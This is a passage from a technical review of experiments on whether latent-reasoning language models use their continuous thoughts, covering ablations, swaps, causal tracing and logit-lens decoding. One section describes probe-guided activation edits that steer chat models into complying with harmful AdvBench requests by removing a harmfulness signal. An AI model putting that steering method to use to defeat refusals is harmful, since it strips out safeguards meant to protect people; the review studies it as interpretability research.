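Replacing the thoughts can also correct answers. In the finished two-option model, replacing them with zeros preserved 91.9% of the correct answers and corrected 18.0% of the wrong ones. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the original thoughts sometimes interfere. A simpler explanation is that the model is probably less certain when it is wrong, so its answer is easier to change, and with two options almost any change to a wrong answer makes it right. Noise and position means corrected similar shares, 16.2% and 15.5%, which suggests that any disturbance would have a similar effect.

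### Why one kind of replacement is not enough

How much a model appears to rely on its continuous thoughts can depend on what replaces them. In a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B and trained on ProsQA, Jin and colleagues found that replacing the thoughts with zeros changed 36.9% of the answers, while noise changed 1.4% and position means changed 0.4%. An experimenter who tried only zeros would conclude that the model relied heavily on its thoughts.

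The zeros themselves probably caused the damage, since the CODI model that Aswal and colleagues built on Llama solved ProsQA just as well with no thoughts at all. Abnormal thoughts seem to disrupt such a model more than missing ones. CODI normalises each vector before feeding it back, so the model probably never received an all-zero vector in training.

Position means have the opposite weakness, because they may hardly change the thought. Aswal and colleagues found that in their CODI model on Llama, 89% of the variance in the thoughts on ProsQA was between positions and only 7% between problems. The third thought, for example, was much the same for every puzzle, so its average was close to the vector it would replace. This would explain the 0.4%, though it also means the thoughts contained little information about the individual puzzle. Noise is useful here because it erases even that information,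 and it still had almost no effect.

If replacing a continuous thought changes the model's answers, the result is hard to interpret, because the new vector may simply have disrupted the model. Unchanged answers are more informative, because if the replacement removed all of the thought's information about the problem, the model did not need the thought to carry that information.

On arithmetic, replacing thoughts with position averages gives clearer evidence that their contents matter. Aswal and colleagues replaced each thought with the average for its position, which preserves information about the position but removes anything specific to the problem. For the GPT-2 models, this reduced arithmetic accuracy more than any other partial replacement they tested. As a control, they added random noise to the original thoughts, with a magnitude equal to the typical distance between a position's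 average and the overall average. The noise did not substantially reduce accuracy, so a small disturbance alone does not explain the drop.

### Latent reasoning about images

Replacement has been tested most thoroughly in models that reason about pictures, where experimenters can make an uninformative vector that still resembles a real latent thought. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four vision-language models, ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet. Between stretches of text, these models produce a short run of latent tokens trained to resemble the features of a helper image, which is often a crop of the part of the picture that matters for the question.

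Viveiros and colleagues replaced these tokens with features from a crop of an unrelated picture, with noise or with zeros, or skipped them altogether. On two tests of visual perception, BLINK and V*, at least one of the four interventions always left accuracy within two percentage points of normal. On VisCoT, the main source of training data for three of the models, the accuracies were as follows (LanteRn's are from after reinforcement learning):

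| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet before reinforcement learning | Monet after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 83% | 76% | 83% |
| From an unrelated picture | 64% | 73% | 82% | 75% | 81% |
| Noise | 61% | 74% | 82% | 71% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 82% | 41% | 85% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 82% | 78% | 83% |

Before reinforcement learning, Monet loses 35 points when its latent tokens are replaced with zeros, but only one when they are replaced with features from an unrelated picture, and it gains two with no latent tokens. It therefore doesn't need its own tokens to reach 76%. Picking the best of four interventions makes it more likely that one will look harmless, but significance tests also found that, for every model, at least one intervention caused no significant drop.

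A test that keeps finding no effect may be unable to detect one. To check, Viveiros and colleagues trained LanteRn on pictures with the relevant region blacked out, so that only the helper image contained the information. This model scored 75% with correct latent tokens computed from the helper image, 61% with features from an unrelated picture, and 59% with noise or zeros, the same as a model trained with pause tokens. A LanteRn model trained on the unmasked pictures scored between 78% and 80% with any of these replacements or the correct tokens. Replacing latent tokens therefore does detect dependence on them when the training pictures lack information that the tokens supply.

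A model can depend on its latent tokens and still perform poorly if it can't produce good ones. In another experiment, LanteRn was trained on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where guessing scores 25%. It scored 86% with correct latent tokens computed from a helper image, 33% with its own, and 26% with noise. A pause-token model scored 34%. If the experimenters had replaced only the model's own tokens, they would have seen a small drop from 33% and missed how much better the model does with correct ones.

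### Edits guided by a probe

Zeros and noise erase a whole thought. A more selective test changes one property and leaves the rest of the vector nearly intact. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, used a probe for this, a small linear classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether a request is harmful. If $P(e)$ is the probe's estimate for a state $e$, they looked for the shortest edit that brings it below a threshold $P_0$:

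$$\min_{\epsilon,\,v}\ |\epsilon| \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(e + \epsilon v) \le P_0, \quad \lVert v\rVert_2 = 1$$

For a logistic probe, $P(e) = \sigma(w\cdot e + b)$, the solution moves $e$ directly against the probe's weights $w$ by a distance of $\big(w \cdot e + b - \log\tfrac{P_0}{1-P_0}\big)/\lVert w\rVert$. The edit takes place only at layers where the probe is accurate enough, and only if the probe's initial estimate for the state is above a second, higher threshold.

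Zhang and colleagues applied the edits to four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters, at the written reasoning steps, at five continuous thoughts in a Coconut version, or at every generated token. An edit succeeds on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, if the model complies, and on PersonalityEdit if the model takes on a cheerful persona. GPT-4o judged the outputs. The AdvBench success rate was zero before editing, so the table gives only the rate afterwards.

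| Model | AdvBench, written steps | AdvBench, thoughts | AdvBench, all tokens | Persona, written steps | Persona, thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 26.0 → 100% | 3.0 → 3.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% | 100% | 31.3 → 46.8% | 22.0 → 17.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% | 100% | 8.0 → 93.8% | 7.5 → 9.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% | 9.4% | 22.0 → 75.3% | 7.5 → 6.3% |

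They conclude that the thoughts are placeholders with little influence on the output. The persona results fit this conclusion in all four models, but the AdvBench results fit it clearly only in the two Llamas. In Qwen, the written steps are barely easier to steer than the thoughts. In Falcon, even editing every token mostly fails, so the 0% for its thoughts is weak evidence that they are placeholders.

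The larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on PrOntoQA's logic puzzles but tested them on harmful requests and personas. Nothing in PrOntoQA would teach a model to represent harm or cheerfulness in its thoughts. In the truncation experiments, smaller Coconut models also solved PrOntoQA without any thoughts, so these models may never have needed them. Even if a thought were essential to solving a logic puzzle, it might still have no effect on whether the model agrees to a harmful request.

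The experimenter can also edit more positions in a written chain, which usually has dozens of tokens, than in the five continuous thoughts. If the probe does not classify a thought as harmful, the method leaves it unchanged, so the failures may include thoughts that were never edited. A fairer comparison would train the models on the test task and edit the same number of positions in each.

### Replacing one thought at a time

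Replacing all the thoughts at once doesn't show which ones matter. Li and colleagues zeroed a single thought, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how many answers changed. The effect varied by thought, and in several models it was largest in the middle of the sequence. On GSM8K, zeroing one thought changed 10% to 20% of answers or more in several models, but on CommonsenseQA it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and models built on stronger base models were less sensitive.

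Li and colleagues then asked how far a disturbance travels. They zeroed thought $t$, stopped the model at a later thought $s$, and measured how much its predictions for the correct answer had shifted:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}} \,\big\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{do}(t)}\big)\Big], \qquad t < s$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the answer's tokens. In models that write their reasoning, each step mostly affected the next, but in latent models the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it tended to run straight from early thoughts to the last. So latent thoughts do not seem to form a chain in which each depends mainly on the one before. However, this result shares the weaknesses of both replacing thoughts with zeros and truncation.

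*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead concludes that early thoughts matter most and calls them "causal hubs". It tests Coconut and CODI models of three to eight billion parameters. Its ablation is a truncation that keeps the first $k$ of six thoughts and drops the rest. Dropping all six changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first reduced this to 8.7%. The first thought therefore accounts for 2.0 points and the other five for 8.7, or about 1.7 each. The first thought's advantage is very small, and the share of changed answers would fall in a similar way as more thoughts are kept if all six mattered equally.

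Their edits to the second thought had a larger effect. One version turns the vector part of the way towards a thought from a similar training problem while keeping its length. Another takes a single step along the gradient, in the direction that makes the correct answer more likely:

$$z_2' = z_2 - \eta\,\lVert z_2\rVert\,\frac{\nabla_{z_2}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert\nabla_{z_2}\mathcal{L}\rVert}$$

The turn changed 21.5% of answers and the gradient step 24.1%, each more than twice as many as dropping every thought. Editing an early thought can clearly change the answer. But a gradient step moves the thought in the direction to which the output is most sensitive, and almost any input to a neural network has such a direction. To show that early thoughts are special, Chang and colleagues would have to make the same edits to later thoughts, and edits of the same size in random directions. Without those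 comparisons, Li and colleagues' uneven profile, with its peaks in the middle, is better evidence about where the influence lies.

### Gradient directions and degrees of use

Aswal and colleagues did include a random control when they used gradients to find the part of a thought that matters. For problem $i$ and thought $t$, they computed $g_{i,t} = \nabla_{h_{i,t}}\mathcal{L}_i$, the direction in which a small change to the thought alters the loss fastest. They stacked these gradients into a matrix $G_t$ and kept its leading singular vectors, as many as it took to capture 95% of the total squared size. These vectors form the columns of $B_t$ and span the gradient subspace. The intervention rescales the part of the thought that lies in this subspace and leaves the rest alone:

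$$h_{i,t} \leftarrow h_{i,t} + (\alpha - 1)\,B_t B_t^{\top} h_{i,t}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes that part, $\alpha = 1$ leaves it unchanged, and larger values amplify it, up to 100 times. The control applies the same scaling in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

On arithmetic, deleting the gradient directions from the GPT-2 models had the following effect on accuracy:

| Model | Unchanged | Gradient directions deleted | Random directions deleted |
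|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% |
| Coconut, perturbed schedule | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Pause tokens | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% |

Coconut's gradient subspace spans about 127 of the 768 dimensions. Deleting it does nearly as much damage as removing the thoughts entirely (7.7%), although the model still answers in its usual format. The random deletion removes a component of about the same length but lowers accuracy by only one point, so the damage depends on which directions are removed. This is some of the strongest evidence that Coconut uses the contents of its thoughts on arithmetic.

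Removing a model's thoughts can miss that the model relies on them when they are present, even if it can solve the problems without them. The perturbed Coconut scored 39.1% without thoughts, probably by writing out its steps, but only 9.9% with the thoughts in place and the gradient directions deleted.

On ProsQA, deleting the gradient directions changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.6 points. Amplifying them changed 2.4% of Coconut's answers at $\alpha = 25$, 17.2% at 50 and 34.4% at 100, while amplifying random directions never changed more than 1.2%. The random edits had less effect even though they were larger. The gradient subspace contains about 3% of the length of a typical thought in Coconut, whereas a random subspace of the same size would contain about 12%.

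Aswal and colleagues argue from these results that how much a model uses its thoughts varies with the task and the model, and that thoughts may still influence a model that can answer without them. Arithmetic supports this well, since the same deletion lowers Coconut's score by 26 points, CODI's by six and the pause-token model's by three.

The argument is weaker for ProsQA. At $\alpha = 100$, the amplified part of a Coconut thought is more than twice as long as the whole original thought, which never happens in a normal run. The result shows that a strong enough signal in the thoughts could change the answer, but not that the model ordinarily produces such a signal. Even at $\alpha = 100$, amplification changed only 1.2% of CODI's answers, against 0.9% for random directions. It changed 49.4% of the pause-token model's answers, a larger share than for Coconut, so this kind of sensitivity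 does not require feeding vectors back.

Large amplifications are also hard to interpret on arithmetic. At $\alpha = 1.5$, amplifying the gradient directions changes more answers than amplifying random ones, 16.1% against 10.7% in Coconut and 17.7% against 7.6% in CODI. At $\alpha = 10$ the order reverses, with 65.7% against 79.9% in Coconut and 37.5% against 58.2% in CODI. Amplifying random directions this much probably pushes the thoughts so far from anything the model has processed that it breaks down. The small amplifications and the deletions keep the thoughts closer to normal, so they are better evidence of what the model uses.

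## Swapping continuous thoughts between problems

Unlike noise, a swap can show whether a continuous thought controls the answer or whether the new vector merely disrupted the model. The experimenter runs the model on a donor problem $B$, saves its thought $k$, and writes that vector over thought $k$ while the model works on a recipient problem $A$. The earlier thoughts stay as they are and the model recomputes the later ones, which is the rule Li and colleagues followed when they zeroed single thoughts:

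$$\tilde z_j = z_j^{A}\ \ (j<k), \qquad \tilde z_k = z_k^{B}, \qquad \tilde z_j = g\big(F_\theta(E(x^{A}), \tilde z_1,\dots,\tilde z_{j-1})_{\text{last}}\big)\ \ (j>k)$$

An experimenter who knows what the donor thought contains can work out the answer it should lead to in the recipient problem. If the model gives that answer, it used the content. If it gives another wrong answer, the swap probably disrupted it. If it keeps its original answer, the swapped thought did not determine the answer, though the question or the other thoughts may have supplied the same information. Unlike a vector of zeros, the donor thought is one the model produced and has a normal length, but the model has never processed it with this question.

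Swaps can be informative even without a predicted answer. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested Render-of-Thought, a model whose latent states imitate images of written solutions. Its accuracy fell from 43% to 1% when they deleted those states or replaced them with noise of the same length. That result alone would suggest that the model depended on them completely. But it still scored 42% with states from a different problem, so it needed something of the right kind in those positions, but not information about the problem it was solving.

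### Swaps without a predicted answer

Zhang and colleagues, whose probe-guided edits to Coconut's thoughts had little effect, also swapped reasoning between randomly chosen questions. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and the same four chat models as before. In one condition the model received another question's written steps, and in the other, another question's five continuous thoughts.

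| Model | Accuracy, written steps swapped | Answers changed | Accuracy, thoughts swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2 → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7 → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0% | 23.1% |

For Llama 2 and Falcon, the results with written steps are almost exactly what one would expect if the models simply adopted the donor's answer. An unrelated letter is right about 25% of the time and differs from the original answer about 75% of the time. (Llama 2's starting score of 75.2% is the same as that of Qwen 2.5, a much stronger model, so it may be a misprint.)

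Swapping the thoughts hardly affected accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models do not reason with them. But the swaps changed between 8% and 23% of the answers. On Llama 3, nearly a fifth changed while accuracy stayed at 61%, so about as many answers must have become right as became wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not count how many of the new answers matched the donor problem's answer, so the changes could come from the donor's content or from a general disturbance.

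The larger problem is that the models may not need continuous thoughts to answer MMLU questions. As with the probe-guided edits, Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on PrOntoQA, and many MMLU questions test knowledge more than multi-step reasoning. If a model answers from the question alone, swapping its thoughts will leave its accuracy unchanged, whatever the thoughts do on other tasks. The experiment shows that these models don't use their thoughts much on MMLU, but it can't show that continuous thoughts are placeholders in general.

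Chang and colleagues moved a donor's entire sequence of thoughts into another problem and call the result "plan transfer", but their numbers hardly support this. The transplant changed 2.5% of answers, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95.0%. It moved the model towards the donor's answer in 48.3% of cases, about what tiny random shifts up or down would produce. Removing all the thoughts had changed 10.7% of answers, so using another problem's thoughts did less damage than having none, much as in Render-of-Thought.

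### The team problem

Cywinski and colleagues used problems for which they could predict the effect of a swap. They wrote 20 templates, each needing three steps of arithmetic, and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one of them, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each current member recruits 2 additional people. The solution is

$$3+5=8, \qquad 8\times 2=16, \qquad 8+16=24$$

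Based on the logit lens, their CODI model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, appears to store the first intermediate value (8) in its third thought and the second (16) in its fifth. They then swapped thoughts between problems to check whether the model uses these values.

They averaged the vectors at the same position over several problems instead of taking a vector from a single donor. Averaging over problems that share an intermediate value preserves that value but blurs their other numbers and their wording. They made one average from problems with the same intermediate values as the recipient and another from problems with different ones. Both averages come from other problems, so if vectors from other problems were harmful in themselves, both should lower accuracy.

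Only different-value donors lowered accuracy, and only at the third and fifth thoughts. Same-value donors had no effect at any position. Random vectors after the fifth thought also did no harm, which fits the truncation result that the sixth thought adds nothing. This is stronger evidence than any of the replacement experiments because the comparison with same-value donors shows that the damage depends on which number the donor vector contains.

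Cywinski and colleagues then tested whether the wrong number leads to the right wrong answer. They overwrote the fifth thought with an average for some other second value. Suppose that this value is 30. The model should then add 30 to the 8 it already has:

$$8+30=38$$

The prediction is specific because 38 is not the recipient's answer and usually not the answer to any of the donor problems. For example, three donor problems with a second value of 30 could be $10\times3$, $6\times5$ and $15\times2$, with final answers of 40, 36 and 45. A model that copied a finished answer from the donors would tend to give numbers like these. To reach 38, it has to combine the 30 from the swapped thought with the 8 from its own problem.

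The model almost never gave the predicted answer without a swap. Swapping made that answer significantly more common, and much more common than inserting a random vector in the same place did. This rules out that the swaps merely disrupted the model and sometimes produced the predicted number by luck. The effect held whether the donor problems used the recipient's template or other templates, so the model seems to store the value in a format that does not depend on the story around it.

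Most answers still did not change as predicted. Cywinski and colleagues note that they altered only one vector, while the question still pointed to the original answer. A model that keeps its original answer may therefore have used both the swapped-in thought and the question but given the question more weight.

They ran this test only on the fifth thought. The prediction would be less clear for the third thought because the calculation uses the first value twice. If a donor vector changed the 8 to a 10, a model that used the new value both times would compute $10\times2=20$ and answer 30, while a model that took the first value from the question again for the final addition would answer 28.

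### Erasing the numbers from the question

The sufficiency test removes the question's influence by blurring its numbers, as in the experiment described earlier, where putting the original thoughts back restored some of the lost accuracy. Cywinski and colleagues also tried averaged thoughts from other problems, which shows what in the thoughts does the work:

| Question | Thoughts put in | Accuracy |
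|---|---|---|
| Intact | The model's own | about 55% |
| Blurred | From the original problem | about 20% |
| Blurred | Averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values | about 20% |
| Blurred | Averaged over problems with different intermediate values | No recovery |

The same-value donors come from other problems and share little with the original thoughts except the intermediate values, yet they restore just as much accuracy. So when the thoughts alone are enough to produce the right answer, the answer appears to depend on the intermediate values in them.

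The gap between 20% and 55% is harder to explain. The last step in the team problem is to add the two intermediate values, and the thoughts contain both. If the model relied only on its thoughts for that step, replacing the question with an average of 50 questions should have done little harm. Perhaps the model normally takes one of the two values from the question. But it never saw such an average in training, so part of the drop may come from disruption, as with zeros and noise. The 20% is therefore probably a low estimate of what the model can do with the thoughts alone.

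### Early and late thoughts

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, avoided the conflict with the question in another way, by choosing donors that agree with the recipient on everything outside the thoughts that affects the answer. They trained a very small CODI model, with three layers, on chains of modular arithmetic. Given three numbers $x_1, x_2, x_3$, it has to compute

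$$s_2 = x_1x_2+1 \pmod{50}, \qquad s_3 = s_2x_3+1 \pmod{50}$$

and answer with $s_3$. The donor problem has the same $x_3$ but a different $s_2$. For example, the inputs 3, 4, 5 give $s_2=13$ and an answer of 16, while 2, 7, 5 give $s_2=15$ and an answer of 26. If the model takes $s_2$ from a swapped state and $x_3$ from the question, it should answer 26 to the first problem.

Such swaps changed the answer mainly at the token that opens the latent phase and at the first two thoughts, and the effect quickly disappeared at later thoughts. Liang and Pan saw the same pattern when they corrupted $x_2$ in a problem and then inserted states from the correct version. Inserting states at the opening token, after the second layer, recovered every correct answer. Inserting them at the first thought recovered around 80% of correct answers, at the second around 70%, and at later thoughts none.

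The opening token has the largest effect, although it is not a continuous thought. By that point, the model has already computed much of $s_2$ in its ordinary pass through the layers while reading the question, and the first thoughts continue from that result. In this task, at least, part of the unwritten reasoning happens before the latent iterations begin.

The late thoughts still contain the value, even though swapping them has little effect. Liang and Pan also blocked the answer position from attending to the opening token, the thoughts and the closing token. Accuracy fell to 3.8%, but reopening any one of the first four thoughts restored most of it. The third and fourth thoughts can therefore each supply $s_2$ when nothing else does. Swapping only one of them probably changes little because the answer position can still read the original value elsewhere. An early swap avoids this problem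 because the model recomputes the later copies from the altered one. Swapping one thought can thus miss information that the model stores in several places.

The last input, $x_3$, seems to go straight from the question to the answer position, where the model combines it with $s_2$. When Liang and Pan corrupted $x_3$ instead, inserting the correct states at the thoughts recovered no correct answers, but doing so at the answer position, after the second layer, recovered all of them.

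However, complete recovery so close to the output is not very informative on its own. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar swap in a model that writes out its reasoning. Overwriting the full state just before the model mentioned a candidate answer made it mention a different, chosen candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% for a state from a random position. The paper calls such success "close to expected", because this state must contain whatever the later layers need to produce the next word. The model's final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases. Swaps of early thoughts are more convincing because several steps of computation remain after the swap and the experimenter checks the final answer.

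### Causal tracing

Aswal and colleagues measured how much of the original behaviour a swap can bring back, using a method called causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model solves the original problem.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives a partner problem with a different answer.
3. In the patched run, it receives the partner problem again, but the experimenter overwrites its hidden states at a chosen site with those from the clean run.

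A site $s$ is one layer at one position, or at a group of positions such as the whole question or all the thoughts. Aswal and colleagues measure how far the model's predictions in the corrupted and patched runs are from those in the clean run, using the KL divergence averaged over the answer's tokens, and compute the recovery:

$$\mathrm{IE}(s) = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{patched})}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{clean} \,\|\, \text{corrupted})}$$

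A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restores the original output, 0 means it has no effect, and a negative value means it moves the output further from the original. For Coconut on arithmetic, the average divergence is 10.16 in the corrupted run and 3.17 after patching all six thoughts, so the recovery is $1-3.17/10.16=0.69$.

On ProsQA, patching the thoughts recovers almost nothing. For Coconut on GPT-2, patching the whole question gives a recovery of 0.90, while patching all the thoughts gives 0.07. Truncation could not rule out that the thoughts offer a second route to the answer, but this result makes a strong second route unlikely, since the correct thoughts barely move the model away from the partner's answer. Aswal and colleagues did find a small effect when they patched only the outputs of the attention step, so the influence may not be exactly zero.

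Arithmetic is different. The table shows recoveries for the GPT-2 models, calculated from the average divergences that Aswal and colleagues report.

| Model | Whole question | All thoughts | First thought only | Sixth thought only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Coconut, perturbed schedule | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| CODI | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Pause tokens | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

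In both versions of Coconut, restoring the thoughts brings back more of the original output than restoring the question. Aswal and colleagues say the same of CODI, but their averages are higher for the question (0.60) than for the thoughts (0.48). The discrepancy might come from how they averaged over layers and problems. Restoring all the thoughts together recovers much more than restoring any single thought, and in CODI the thoughts have a large effect even when the question calls for a different answer.

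The recoveries need not add up to 1. Coconut's two add up to 1.21, so the question and the thoughts must contain some of the same information.

The pause tokens serve as a control because they recover 0.43 without feeding any vector back. The patch overwrites hidden states inside the network, and even at a pause token these contain information that attention has collected from the question. Much of the recovery from "thoughts" may therefore come from computation at the extra positions rather than the feedback. The feedback probably explains the difference in the single-thought columns. In Coconut and CODI, patching the first thought recovers far more than patching the sixth, as one would expect if the model recomputes the later thoughts from the first. In the pause-token model, which has no such feedback, patching the first or the sixth position recovers about the same amount.

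On Llama, the thoughts recover less, 0.20 for Coconut and 0.29 for CODI, compared with 0.49 and 0.55 for the question. Coconut's weak result is consistent with its low arithmetic accuracy with that base model, where its thoughts add little over answering directly.

### How far the results extend

The clearest cases of control come from problems with a fixed structure. For the team problem, Cywinski and colleagues knew which thoughts held the two intermediate values and how the last step combined them. Without that knowledge, an experimenter could still swap thoughts but could not predict the new answer. Ordinary word problems vary in length and often have several valid solutions, so the same value might appear in a different thought or not at all.

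Liang and Pan's results on longer problems suggest that this is a practical concern. With two or three steps, their model formed every intermediate value in its latent phase. With four or more, usually only the last one or two were readable, and giving the model more thoughts did not reliably help. When they replaced the modulus 50 with a prime number, accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable in the thoughts. Their explanation is that many steps under a composite modulus map several values to the same result, so the model can discard part of the history and still be right. Under a prime modulus, every step with a nonzero input keeps all the values distinct. A layout of thoughts found on short problems may therefore not carry over to harder ones, even in the same type of model.

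The successful targeted swaps also come from small models, one with three layers and one with one billion parameters. In Chang and colleagues' models, which have three to eight billion parameters, transplanting every thought changed only 2.5% of answers. Those models also performed almost as well with no thoughts at all, so the transplants may have had little effect more because the models barely needed the thoughts than because they were larger. Both successful cases used CODI, which trains a model to write out its steps while it learns to reason in vectors. Cywinski and colleagues suspect that this encourages the model to store intermediate values in a form close to words and numbers. A model that learned latent reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, without written solutions to imitate, might store them in ways that make it much harder to choose a donor.

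## Decoding continuous thoughts into words and numbers

The swaps in the team problem depended on knowing which thought contained which number, and Cywinski and colleagues had learned this from the logit lens. The lens treats a hidden state as if the model were about to produce a word from it. For the state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, it gives

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{(\ell)})\big)$$

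where LN is the normalisation that the model applies before its output matrix $W$. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and experimenters usually look at the top ten or fewer.

The formula assumes that the state lies in the coordinates the model uses for its output. In ordinary text this holds at the last layer, because training requires the last state to predict the next word. A continuous thought is also a last-layer state, but no loss requires it to predict a word. The lens may still work on Coconut, because Coconut starts out as a model that writes its steps. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and its output. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Superposition?* that the lens then measures how closely a thought resembles the embeddings of ordinary words, which is relevant because the thought will be the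 next input. This argument is weaker for CODI, where a small learned network changes the vector before it re-enters the model.

Below the last layer the assumption is less safe. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$p_t^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_t^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)\big)$$

The tuned lens fits $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the readout from layer $\ell$ matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. It helps trace how a thought forms across layers, but adds nothing to reading the finished thought, because the last layer needs no correction. It can also mislead, because the correction may learn to infer the final prediction from information in a layer where the model has not yet computed it.

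Both lenses show only single tokens. In their arithmetic experiments, Dilgren and Wiegreffe let the first non-zero whole-number token stand for a longer number, so "5" counts as 0.5.

### Searching for a known solution

In one arithmetic problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The solution is 10×3=30, 5×8=40, 30+40=70. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the lens to Coconut on GPT-2 and found most of these numbers among the three highest-ranked tokens. There are seven states to read, six that re-enter the model as thoughts and a seventh that it computes at the position of the sixth thought.

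| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers from the solution | 3, 10 | 30 | none | 5, 8 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

It is easy to pick out one attractive example by eye, so they wrote a backtracking search that checks every problem in the same way:

1. Check that the correct answer is among the top ten tokens where the model gives its answer.
2. Look for the operands of the last step (here 30 and 40) among the top ten tokens of earlier states.
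3. Look for the operands of those steps in states that are earlier still, until every step has a place.

The search ignores operators such as plus and minus signs, which rarely appear in the readout. A lenient version also accepts numbers from the question as operands. Many problems have more than one valid solution, so the search tries up to ten known solutions for each.

The strict search found the original solution in 54% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, and some valid solution in 65%. The lenient search found a valid solution in 93%. For Coconut on Llama and both CODI models, the lenient search succeeded in 65% to 71% of correct answers and the strict search in only 8% to 17%. These three models seem to store results without the numbers used to compute them. The lenient search therefore mostly tests whether the intermediate results appear in a possible order.

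With ten tokens at each of seven positions, some solutions might appear by chance. As a baseline, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched the readout for five solutions of the same length from other problems. At least one of the five appeared in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the readout does not contain enough numbers to match almost any solution. But solutions to other problems usually have different operands and a different answer, which makes this baseline easy to beat. A harder baseline would use wrong calculations that start from the numbers in the same question and end at the same answer.

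On problems the models got wrong, the lenient search still found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, usually alongside a stronger wrong one. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends with $100, and the model has to find how much she started with. The readout contained 40 and, at a low rank, the correct answer, 60. But 140 ranked much higher, and the model answered 140, apparently because it added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it.

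Longer solutions are harder to find. For Coconut on GPT-2, the lenient search succeeds on 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of five-step problems. For CODI on GPT-2, the figures are 85% and 20%. Part of this decline comes from the test itself, which requires every number in the solution to appear, and longer solutions have more numbers. Coconut's training may also contribute, because it provided two thoughts per written step for only three steps.

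Some of the failures come from the search, not the model. In one problem, three people have 36, 40 and 46 crabs. The listed solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46, but 76 never appears in the thoughts. Coconut seems to have added all three numbers at once, which is valid but differs from the listed solution.

### Finding a solution that nobody supplied

Backtracking needs a solution to look for, so it says little about a wrong answer that the model reached by an unknown route. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, builds a solution from the thoughts and checks each step by editing the question:

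1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in a thought as the result of a step. List every calculation that gives this result from two or three available numbers, which can come from the question, from earlier results or from a preceding state.
2. For each candidate calculation, change one number in the question that it depends on and run the model again. Check whether the thought now shows the result that the calculation predicts. Make three such edits.
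3. Start from the step that gives the final answer and work backwards, joining the steps into a solution.

In one problem, Ali has 22 medals, Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. The third thought of CODI on Llama shows 17. Both 22−5 and 5+22−10 make 17, but the edits separate them:

| Edit to the question | 5+22−10 predicts | 22−5 predicts | The thought shows |
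|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 7 | 17 | 17 |

The fifth thought shows 39, which passes all three edits as 22+17. The answer, 390, passes two of three as 39×10.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran this on 460 problems whose numbers are all different and fit into single tokens. For Coconut on GPT-2, they could assemble and verify a full solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three edits, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The 93% is too high, because the wrong calculation 5+22−10 also passes one edit. The 67% may be too low, because a step can fail when the model miscalculates the edited problem.

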